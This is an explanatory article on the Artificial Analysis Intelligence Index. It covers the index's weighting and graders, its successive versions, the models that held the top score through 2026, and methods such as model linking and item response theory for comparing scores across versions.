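# The rise of the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

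## How the index turns test results into one score

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a score from 0 to 100 that sums up how well a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, does on a set of tests. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company based in San Francisco, dates the first version to January 2024. People often gauge AI progress by the frontier score, the highest index score of any listed model on a given date. Artificial Analysis names Bloomberg, J.P. Morgan and the US Federal Reserve among the institutions that have cited its work.

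The company has repeatedly replaced the tests. Each numbered version of the index has its own tests, weights and graders, so a 50 under one version is not equivalent to a 50 under another. Every score therefore needs a version and date.

### The company and its customers

Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron began the project in 2023 as a side project. Hill-Smith was building a legal research assistant and could find nobody who independently tested models and compared their quality with their speed and cost. In a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), he said the company runs the tests itself because labs prompt their own models in whatever way gets the best results. Google, for instance, reported that Gemini 1.0 Ultra beat GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, using a score for which Gemini worked through each question 32 times. A lab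 could also give testers a better model than its customers get, so Artificial Analysis opens accounts under other domain names and repeats the tests without identifying itself.

The public website is free and no lab pays to appear on it, but Artificial Analysis sells services to companies of the kind it ranks, much as a credit-rating agency does. It advertises subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter, custom benchmarking, and "AI Launch Support", which supplies a company launching an AI product with performance figures, brand assets and "independent validation". Its defenses against bias are its published method, the incognito runs and, as Hill-Smith told Latent Space, every lab's desire to be sure that its competitors cannot manipulate the results.

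Subscribers also receive the State of AI reports, industry reviews that the company describes as quarterly. Each has a free Highlights edition and a longer paid edition that adds coverage of individual model releases, agents and prices. Artificial Analysis (2025) issued Highlights for the third quarter of 2025, and in early 2026 the company published a 2025 Year-End Edition covering models released through December. No public edition covering 2026 seems to have appeared by early December 2026, though subscribers may have received some. The public record for 2026 therefore consists of the company's announcements and its live leaderboard.

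### The calculation

The index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis converts a model's result on each test into a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by the test's weight, adds up the products and puts the total on a scale of 100. Version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, has four categories of tests, each worth 25% of the score.

| Category | Evaluation | Weight | Tasks × attempts | What earns credit |
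|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 × 1 | Elo rating against other models |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 × 1 | Share of objectives met; zero for breaking a guardrail |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 × 5 | Meeting every criterion |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 × 3 | Rubric score; zero for failing a blocking check |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 × 3 | Passing every test |
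| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 × 3 | Passing every test |
| | CritPt v2 (Hard Subset) | 10% | 40 × 5 | Correct answer |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | 3,000 × 1 | Accuracy (10%) and not hallucinating (5%) |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 × 1 | Correct answer |

AA-Briefcase consists of tasks from simulated business projects that run over several weeks and include thousands of source files. In AutomationBench-AA, models carry out office workflows across simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and similar products. GDP.pdf contains questions about long professional documents. In FrontierCode, models change real open-source software and are scored on whether a maintainer would accept the change. The two Terminal-Bench evaluations test models on tasks at a computer's command line. CritPt tests research-level physics, and HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up selection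 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, counts for 10% of the index through correct answers and 5% through not making up wrong ones. A model that declined each of the 3,000 questions would get all 5 points for not making up answers and none of the 10 for correct ones.

When answers are either right or wrong, Artificial Analysis mostly uses pass@1 scoring, which counts each attempt separately. If a model attempts a task several times, the results are averaged, so one success does not earn full credit for the task. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks with three attempts each, or 198 attempts in total. A model that succeeds in 120 of them scores 60.6%, which adds about 6.1 points to its index score.

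AA-Briefcase needs an extra step, because its result is an Elo rating. Elo ratings come from chess and rest on head-to-head comparisons: a model's rating rises when its work beats another model's. Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5 (medium) at 1000, fits the other ratings around it, and then converts each rating with the formula

(Elo − 500) / 2000

where anything below 0 counts as 0 and anything above 1 counts as 1. An Elo of 1500 becomes (1500 − 500) / 2000 = 0.5, and at 15% weight that adds 7.5 points to the index. GPT-5.5 (medium) itself gets 3.75 points. The best rating at the launch of version 5, 1812 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, works out at about 9.8 of the 15 points on offer. The company freezes a model's rating for index purposes when it adds the model, so later arrivals do not drag older scores up or down.

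Artificial Analysis (2026) published enough results with version 5.0 to show where half of the leading score comes from. Claude Opus 5.5 (max) scored 46% on FrontierCode, 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, 61% on CritPt and 68% on HLE-Diamond. Those four evaluations make up 50% of the index's weight. They contribute 6.9, 8.9, 6.1 and 6.8 points respectively, or just under 29 of the model's 58 points.

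The word in brackets after a model's name is its effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at max. That 23-point spread is much larger than the 8 points that separated the best Google model from the leader at the time. GPT-6.1 Sol's spread doubled from 10 points under version 4.3 of the index to 20 under version 5.0. The frontier score usually belongs to a model at or near its highest setting, so someone who runs the same model at a lower setting should not expect the same performance.

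Artificial Analysis keeps other test conditions the same for all models as far as possible. It gives them plain instructions without worked examples. It sets the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0 for non-reasoning models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless a model's lab recommends another value. Reasoning models may write as much as their labs allow.

### Who marks the work

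Language models do much of the grading. Automatic tests, or in CritPt's case the benchmark's official grading server, decide 40% of the index by weight. For another 45%, a single OpenAI model per benchmark does some or all of the grading: GPT-5.6 Luna (medium) on AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf, and GPT-6 Luna (medium) on the rubric part of FrontierCode. On AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, the grader mostly checks answers against a key, which leaves little room for favoritism. GDP.pdf and FrontierCode require more judgment, although the GDP.pdf grader is not told which model wrote the answer.

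The remaining 15% is AA-Briefcase, where graders judge which of two reports has the deeper analysis or looks more professional. A model may rate work more highly when it resembles its own, and Artificial Analysis says it uses judges from different labs to reduce this bias. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash split the comparisons, and three older models from the same labs split the pass-or-fail checks. One of the three judges decides each verdict alone, and a given pass-or-fail check always goes to the same judge, so every model is graded by the same judge on that check. If a judge does favor its own model family, this affects about a third of the verdicts, so the bias is reduced but not removed. Meta and the Chinese labs have no judge on the panel.

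Changing the graders can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three older graders with GPT-5.6 Luna and adopted a corrected version of one evaluation. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 (xhigh) gained 2.7 points.

### What a one-point lead is worth

In an interview about version 3, published in January 2026, Hill-Smith told Latent Space that the company chooses the number of repeats so that an index score is accurate to about plus or minus one point at 95% confidence. It is unclear whether this figure holds for version 5, because small sets of long tasks now account for so much of the score.

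Suppose a model passes 60% of its 210 attempts on Terminal-Bench-Science. If each attempt were an independent draw, the standard error would be about 3.4 percentage points. At 15% weight, that is half an index point, so this evaluation alone would make the index uncertain by about plus or minus one point at 95% confidence. Running the test again would produce less variation than this, because a model will pass some tasks every time and fail others every time. But the other eight evaluations also add noise.

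Even on the old figure, a one-point lead means very little. If two scores are each uncertain by one point and the errors are independent, the difference between them is uncertain by about 1.4 points. Rounding adds to the uncertainty, since published scores of 58 and 57 could be almost two points apart or nearly equal. When version 5 launched, Claude Opus 5.5 (max) scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra (max) scored 57, which was best read as a tie. A gap of four or five points is much harder to attribute to chance.

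### From exam questions to long jobs

| Version | In force | Added or upgraded | Removed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–1.3 | Jan 2024 – Feb 2025 | Question-and-answer tests | – | – |
| 2.0 | Feb – Aug 2025 | Suite included MATH-500, AIME 2024 | – | – |
| 2.1 | Aug 5–6, 2025 | IFBench, AIME 2025 | MATH-500, AIME 2024 | – |
| 2.2 | Aug 6 – Sept 1, 2025 | AA-LCR (long documents) | – | – |
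| 3.0 | Sept – Dec 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | – | Agentic workflows |
| 4.0 | Jan – June 2026 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | Saturation; closer to real work |
| 4.1 | June – Aug 2026 | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | Saturation; more agentic work |
| 4.1.1 | Aug – Sept 2026 | New graders, τ³-Banking update | – | Reliability |
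| 4.2 | Sept 2026 | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | Saturation; gaming |
| 4.3 | Sept 2026 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Harder tasks; more private data |
| 4.3.1–4.3.2 | Sept – Oct 2026 | New judges, new Elo fitting | – | Current judge models |
| 5.0 | Oct – Nov 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam | Real-world use; private data |
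| 5.0.1 | From Nov 2026 | CritPt v2 regraded | – | Sturdier grading |

The early tests were exams in which a model read a question and wrote an answer. MATH-500 is a set of 500 high-school competition problems, AIME is a mathematics contest with whole-number answers, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. About 70% of the index's weight now goes to tasks in which the model uses tools. It runs code, opens files, calls other software, checks the results and tries again. Artificial Analysis has also raised the limits on how long a model can work. It allowed 100 rounds of action on Terminal-Bench Hard, 250 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 500 steps on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and it allows 1,000 on the science edition.

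Much of this happened because tests became saturated, meaning that the best models all scored too high to be told apart. Keeping a saturated test in the average pushes the leaders' scores closer together. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article on version 4.0, described the January 2026 change as a turn from saturated knowledge tests to harder business ones. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, for the same reason. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, in September. The company also removes easier problems from within tests. Its hard subset of CritPt v2 leaves out 30 of the 70 problems because seven leading models had solved them on all five attempts, which deliberately lowers the best models' scores.

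Labs also optimize for whatever the industry measures. Hill-Smith gave the example of competition mathematics, at which models became exceptional without a matching gain in everyday usefulness. The only remedy offered was to keep building new tests. Keeping the questions or answers secret helps prevent the cruder forms of gaming, but outsiders cannot check secret questions for errors. Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share of the index that rests on such private material from 20% to 40% with version 4.2. The company says version 4.3 raised it to 45% and version 5.0 to 60%.

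Revisions have also become more frequent. Version 2.0 lasted almost six months, but in the autumn of 2026 Artificial Analysis released versions 4.2, 4.3 and 5.0 within eight weeks, after initially holding changes back to keep the index stable during a run of major model launches. Version 5.0.1 is the latest entry in the published version history, and the company still used it on its trends page in late November. Readers who see a later label, such as v5.0.2, can check its entry in that history before comparing the score with an older one. Raschka, who republishes the scores in an online gallery of models, records the date of every data pull because the company revises individual models' results as well as the mix of tests.

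## Which model led in each quarter

Only OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic have held the top score on the index. OpenAI led with little or no interruption until July 2025. The leader has changed often since then. Since late May 2026, an Anthropic model has led or tied for the lead except for about two weeks. The table shows the leader at the end of each quarter, scored under the version of the index in use at the time.

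| Quarter | Leader | Score | Version | Released | Lead over next lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1–Q4 | GPT-4 models (OpenAI) | – | Scored in retrospect | From Mar 2023 | – |
| 2024 Q1–Q2 | GPT-4 models (OpenAI) | – | 1 | GPT-4o: May 2024 | – |
| 2024 Q3 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | – | 1 | Sept 2024 | – |
| 2024 Q4 | o1 (OpenAI) | – | 1 | Dec 2024 | – |
| 2025 Q1 | Unclear: an OpenAI reasoning model or Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | – | 2.0 | Gemini: Mar 2025 | – |
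| 2025 Q2 | o3-pro (OpenAI) | 71 | 2.0 | June 2025 | 1 |
| 2025 Q3 | GPT-5 (high) (OpenAI) | 68 | 3.0 | Aug 2025 | 3 |
| 2025 Q4 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) and GPT-5.2 (xhigh) (OpenAI) | 73 | 3.0 | Nov and Dec 2025 | Tie |
| 2026 Q1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 57 | 4.0 | Feb 2026 | 4 at launch |
| 2026 Q2 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), unavailable at the time | 60 | 4.1 | June 9, 2026 | 5 |
| 2026 Q3 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Above 53 | 4.3.x | Sept 22, 2026 | – |
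| 2026 Q4, to early Dec | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Above 59 | 5.0.1 | Nov 9, 2026 | – |

The index did not exist in 2023, so the entries for that year come from tests that Artificial Analysis later ran on older models. The 2024 entries come from charts in its later reports, not the leaderboards of the time. The table therefore gives no scores for either year. The last two scores are lower limits, based on the scores of the models that Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 beat.

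### Where a quarter ends

Artificial Analysis names the model that leads when it finishes a report, which can be weeks after the quarter ends. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q2 2025* (2025) put xAI first with Grok 4 at 73, but xAI released Grok 4 in July. On June 30 the leader was OpenAI's o3-pro at 71, one point ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table lists the leader at the end of each quarter, so xAI never appears in it, because GPT-5 had overtaken Grok 4 by the end of September.

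Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025* (2025) put OpenAI in front for the first quarter of 2025 because of o3 and o4-mini (high), but both came out in mid-April, after the quarter had ended. It also credited Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March, with helping to widen the gap between proprietary and open-weights models. This suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten every earlier model and, if so, Google led for about three weeks. Artificial Analysis does not count that lead, since its next report names Grok 4 as the first model to take the lead from OpenAI.

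Which model led at the end of 2025 depends on the version of the index. Aigazine reported Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 (xhigh) tied at 73 on version 3.0, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 70. The Year-End Edition of Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* puts OpenAI alone in first place, but it uses version 4.0, which came out in January 2026. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* gave the version 4.0 scores for the same three models as 50 for GPT-5.2, 49 for Opus 4.5 and 48 for Gemini 3 Pro.

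### The lead in 2026

One leader per quarter is too coarse for 2026, so the next table lists each new top score and the version changes that moved it.

| Date (2026) | Leader | Score | Version | Next lab's best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 50 | 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.5, 49 |
| Early February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | 4.0 | GPT-5.2, 51 |
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.6, 53 |
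| April 23 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 60 | 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57 |
| May 28 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 4.0 | GPT-5.5, 60.2 |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 4.0 | GPT-5.5, 60 |
| June 16 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 4.1 | GPT-5.5, 55 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 59 |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 4.1.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, 61 |
| September 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 4.3 | Tie |
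| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Above 53 | 4.3.x | GPT-6 Astra, 53 |
| October 27 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 5.0 | GPT-6 Astra, 57 |
| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Above 59 | 5.0.x | GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 17 |

The Decoder reported a score of 50 for GPT-5.2 at the launch of version 4.0 and 51 some weeks later in *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The difference does not affect the order.

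Google led by four points in February, but by April OpenAI and Anthropic had tied it at 57. GPT-5.5 broke the tie, though only at a high effort setting. At medium effort, it scored the same as Claude Opus 4.7 (max) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic retook first place five weeks later by 1.2 points. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported this as a new leader, but the gap is close to the index's margin of error. Fable 5 had a clearer lead, scoring about five points above GPT-5.5 at launch (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

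By mid-July that gap had shrunk to one point, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and Fable 5 at 60. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) describes Fable 5's lead as having narrowed from four points to one, but the four-point lead was over Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. Fable 5's lead over the nearest other lab fell from five points to one.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported a score of 61 for Claude Opus 5 at its launch in July. On September 1, after the change of graders, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the same model at 63 and introduced Fable 5.1 at 66. It called 66 the highest score it had measured, which is true only if the scores of 73 from 2025 are excluded.

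Claude Fable 5.1 led alone for about a week before GPT-6 Astra tied it. Both models scored 53 on the new version 4.3 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Anthropic regained the sole lead with Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and its Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached second place on September 28, according to headlines on Artificial Analysis' *Articles* (2026) page.

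Gemini 4 Carbon ended Anthropic's run, which had lasted exactly five months if the September tie counts (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Carbon scored 59, a day after version 5.0 of the index launched with Opus 5.5 at 58. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 twelve days later. On November 17 Artificial Analysis announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the second-best model, and the next day it described Gemini 4 Neon as a small gain over Carbon. Neon ranked third, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so all three should have scores above 59 unless Carbon's score fell when one evaluation was regraded in November.

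None of these leaders was best on every evaluation. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first on six of ten, Fable 5 had the highest score yet on five of ten, and Carbon led on four of nine (HLE-Diamond, Terminal-Bench-Science, AA-Omniscience and AutomationBench-AA). On AA-Briefcase, a test built from long business projects, Carbon's Elo rating of 1609 was lower than those of three models it beat overall, Grok 4.7 (1638), Meta's Muse Wonder (1659) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro (1678).

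Models with tied scores can differ just as much on individual tests. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on the index, but Astra completed 59% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 52% for Fable 5.1. Astra scored six points higher overall than GPT-5.6 Sol but about 45 Elo points lower on GDPval-AA, which tests tasks from 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis noticed that Astra averaged 24 steps on those tasks, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1.

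### Gains within each version

Gains under different versions of the index cannot be added together, so the only safe way to measure change is to compare top scores on the same tests.

| Version | From | To | Gain | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 71 (o3-pro, June 2025) | 73 (Grok 4, July 2025) | 2 | 1 month |
| 3.0 | 68 (GPT-5, Sept 2025) | 73 (Gemini 3 Pro, Nov 2025) | 5 | 2½ months |
| 4.0 | 50 or 51 (GPT-5.2, Jan 2026) | 64.9 (Fable 5, June 2026) | 14–15 | 5 months |
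| 4.1 | 60 (Fable 5, June 2026) | 61 (Opus 5, July 2026) | 1 | 5 weeks |
| 4.1.1 | 63 (Opus 5, Aug 2026) | 66 (Fable 5.1, Sept 2026) | 3 | Under 1 month |
| 4.3 | 53 (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026) | Above 53 (Opus 5.5, Sept 2026) | – | 2 weeks |
| 5.0 | 58 (Opus 5.5, Oct 27, 2026) | 59 (Carbon, Oct 28, 2026) | 1 | 1 day |

The row for version 2.0 covers only the end of that version's life, and version 4.2 lasted three days, too short to show anything.

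Version 4.0 is the most informative because it stayed in place for five months while three labs traded the lead. The top score rose by almost three points a month in that time. Counting from GPT-5.2's 51, Anthropic's models accounted for nearly half of the rise, in steps of 2, 1.2 and 3.5 points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro added four points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 added about three. The last 3.5 points came from Fable 5, which became unavailable within days, so the top score among models people could keep using rose by closer to 11 points.

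The gains in the shorter rows mostly reflect launch dates, since each depends on one release. The top score rose one point in five weeks under version 4.1 and three points in under a month under 4.1.1. If Anthropic had launched Fable 5.1 a month earlier, the faster gain would have come first. A monthly rate calculated from any of these rows would be close to meaningless.

### Leaders that most people could not use

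Artificial Analysis wrote in July that Fable 5 had held first place since June 9, even though the model was unavailable for part of that time. Fable 5 had been out for three days on June 12, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). During the withdrawal, Artificial Analysis kept Fable 5 at the top of the index with a note that it was unavailable, and named Claude Opus 4.8 as the best model that people could use.

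Google had not yet opened Gemini 4 Carbon to the public when the model took the lead. According to the Chinese news report *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (凤凰网, 2026), Google first gave it to a small number of cybersecurity defenders and set no date for releasing it to anyone else.

A table limited to available models would therefore show 56 instead of 60 at the end of June, with Anthropic ahead of OpenAI by one point instead of five. At the end of October it would show 58 instead of 59, with Anthropic leading instead of Google. That table is the right one for someone choosing a model, but including restricted models gives a better measure of what labs can build. Even that measure is too low, because the index doesn't include models that labs keep to themselves.

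Fable 5's score also partly reflects answers from Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs Fable 5 with a fallback that can pass safety-flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and Artificial Analysis tested it that way. About 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, triggered the fallback. The score is therefore a fair test of what a customer gets, but an imprecise measure of Fable 5 itself, which has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 with extra guardrails. With Fable 5.1, the fallback models wrote about 4% of the output.

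### From one leading lab to several

The State of AI reports compare labs by each lab's best model. At the start of 2025, OpenAI led, and its o1 was the only reasoning model near the top. By the second-quarter report, three labs shared the top five places, and xAI had reached the front less than 500 days after launching its first model. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q3 2025* (2025) placed four US labs in the top seven: OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google.

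That report also called the race closer than ever, but its own scores do not support this. The best models from the top four labs scored 68, 65, 63 and 60, a spread of eight points. In the previous report they scored 73, 71, 70 and 68, a spread of five. The tests changed between reports, so the two spreads are not strictly comparable, but they give no sign of a closer race. The claim fits January 2026 better, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within two points of each other. The Year-End Edition was still inconsistent about which labs led. It names those three in one place, and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic in another, under a heading almost identical to one in the third-quarter report. The launch scores for version 4.0 support including Google.

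In July 2026 Artificial Analysis counted six labs with a model above 50, up from two in early June. Anthropic led with 60, followed by OpenAI with 59 and Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, with 57. SpaceXAI, as Artificial Analysis calls xAI now that it is part of SpaceX, had 54, while Meta and Z AI, another Chinese lab, each had 51. Four of the ten highest-scoring models had come out in the previous eight days. Artificial Analysis says that for most of the time since late 2022, only one or two labs had been at the frontier at once.

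The field did open up that summer, but the jump from two labs to six partly reflects the cutoff Artificial Analysis chose and the index version it used. Z AI and Meta cleared the cutoff by one point, so a cutoff of 52 would have left four labs. The count of two for early June comes from applying version 4.1 retroactively. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46 under that version, but its 57 under version 4.0, which was in use until June 16, would have made Google a third lab.

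Google had the best model in February 2026, then released only smaller Flash models for seven months. On September 4 Artificial Analysis ranked it seventh among labs, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot AI and Z AI. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) placed Google back in the top three by the end of that month. Argon scored 53, which matched GPT-6 Astra and was 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same version of the index. Four weeks later Google released Carbon, which scored nine points higher than Argon on version 5.0 and put Google first.

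## Comparing scores from different versions

In August 2025 the top score was 69, held by OpenAI's GPT-5. On August 6, 2026, when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.1.1, the top score was 63, held by Claude Opus 5. Models had improved a great deal in those twelve months, but the company had repeatedly replaced easy tests with harder ones, so a model of the same ability scored lower.

### How a better model gets a lower score

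Suppose a test makes up 25% of the index and a model scores 90 on it. The test contributes 0.25 × 90 = 22.5 points to the model's index score. If a new test replaces it at the same weight and the model scores 10, the contribution drops to 2.5 points and the index score falls by 20, although the model hasn't changed. A better model that scores 30 on the new test and matches the first model on the others gets an index score only 5 points higher, which is still 15 points below the first model's old score.

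According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 of the index dropped three tests on which the best models scored 90% to 97% and added others, including CritPt, on which GPT-5.2 scored 11.6%.

The next table shows how several version changes affected individual models' scores. Most of the version 4.0 scores in the 4.0 → 4.1 rows come from a copy of the leaderboard dated June 7, 2026, in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026).

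| Change of version | Model | Before | After | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 → 3.0 | Grok 4 | 73 | 65 | −8 |
| 3.0 → 4.0 | GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 73 | 50 | −23 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 | −21 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 | −25 |
| 4.0 → 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | −5 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | −11 |
| 4.1 → 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 63 | +2 |
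| 4.1.1 → 4.3 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| 4.3 → 5.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 | −3 |

Version changes have not affected every model's score equally, so a reader cannot correct for them by adding the same number of points to each score. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost twice as many points as GPT-5.5 in June 2026, probably because version 4.1 put more weight on tasks in which a model works as an agent. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that the weight of the Agents category rose from 25% to 34%. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which had tied at 53, moved in opposite directions and ended seven points apart.

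Results on a single evaluation can shift in the same way. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis reset the Elo ratings on GDPval-AA so that human experts were at 1000, and by October it had reset them again, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) at 1600. A GDPval-AA rating from July is therefore not comparable with one from October.

### Running old models on new tests

The best way to make scores comparable is to run old models on the new tests. Artificial Analysis does this in its State of AI reports, whose charts show models from several years on one version of the index. Because all the models are given the same questions, the top score rises only when a new model outperforms the earlier ones.

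However, Artificial Analysis has labeled some scores, mostly for older models, as estimates awaiting an independent evaluation. How it made these estimates is unclear, and anyone who downloads the data in bulk may not notice the label. If a trend starts from these scores, its early part is doubtful.

Hard tests also do little to distinguish weak models from one another. When version 5.0 came out, Artificial Analysis found that most open-weights models it ran on Terminal-Bench-Science scored under 10%, and those were models from 2026. A model from 2023 would probably score close to zero on that test and on CritPt, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 4.0. On AA-Briefcase, any Elo rating below 500 counts as zero. Those five evaluations carry 65% of the weight, so two old models of quite different ability could get almost the same score. The weaker model could even rank higher, because declining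 to answer earns up to five points on AA-Omniscience, and a slightly better model that guesses would lose them.

The long-run record seems to have ended with version 5. Globaia, which publishes an online dashboard on AI, moved its long-run chart to another index in November 2026 because, it says, version 5 re-scored only the newest models. This fits Artificial Analysis's own trends page, where the charts of capability over time no longer use the Intelligence Index and only the charts comparing current models do.

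### Linking two versions through one model

A simpler method uses a model that has a score under both versions. GPT-5.5 scored 60.2 on version 4.0 and 55 on version 4.1, so adding 5.2 to any version 4.1 score should give its version 4.0 equivalent. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on version 4.1, which converts to 66.2. Compared with GPT-5.2's 50 in January, the top score would have risen by about 16 points in just over six months.

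Gemini 3.1 Pro is an equally legitimate link, and its scores of 57.2 and 46 differ by 11.2. Adding that difference puts Opus 5 at 72.2 and makes the rise 22 points. Changing the linking model therefore changes the estimated pace by more than a third. The estimates are even further apart if the scores are multiplied by a ratio instead, with Opus 5 at about 67 using 60.2 / 55 and about 76 using 57.2 / 46.

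Claude Fable 5 has a real score on both versions, so we can check the links here. Converting its 60 on version 4.1 to version 4.0 gives 65.2 with the GPT-5.5 link and 71.2 with the Gemini link. Its actual score was 64.9. So a link works well between models with similar strengths, and anyone converting a leader's score should use another leader from the same months. This is still only a rule of thumb, because GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had equal scores in September but give links for version 5.0 that differ by seven points.

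The errors also accumulate over several versions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on version 5.0. Converting that score back to version 3.0 through the models in the table gives anything from 90 to 109, depending on which model links the versions at each step. The index has a maximum of 100, so a score of 109 is impossible.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, a method from school testing, uses all the shared results at once instead of relying on one linking model. It treats a result as depending on two unknowns, the ability of whoever takes the test and the difficulty of the test, and estimates both together. The research group Epoch AI uses a version of it, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), with this formula:

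performance = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty. Both are on the same scale, and only the gap between them affects the predicted score. α is the test's slope, or how sharply results improve as capability passes the difficulty. σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%.

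Suppose, for example, that α is 0.1 for every test. A model with a capability of 130 scores σ(3), or 95%, on an easy test with a difficulty of 100. Its successor, with a capability of 140, scores σ(4), or 98%, only three points higher. On a hard test with a difficulty of 150, the two models score σ(−2) and σ(−1), or 12% and 27%. If a benchmarking company replaces the easy test with the hard one between the two releases, its published top score falls from 95% to 27%, but the estimated capability rises from 130 to 140 because the method accounts for the test's difficulty.

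C, D and α are unknown at the start, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the available results. Not every model needs a result on every test, but enough models must have results on both old and new tests to put those tests on the same scale. If only a few do, the long-run trend depends heavily on those few, much as it does with a single linking model. The formula also gives each model one capability value across all tests, which poorly describes a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose standing depended so much on the mix of tests.

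Artificial Analysis adopted the method on October 27, 2026, when it launched the Progress Index alongside version 5.0. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations, with each model at its best effort setting. The company says the index is meant for comparing models released years apart. If version 5 covers only recent models, the Progress Index must also use results from tests the main index has dropped.

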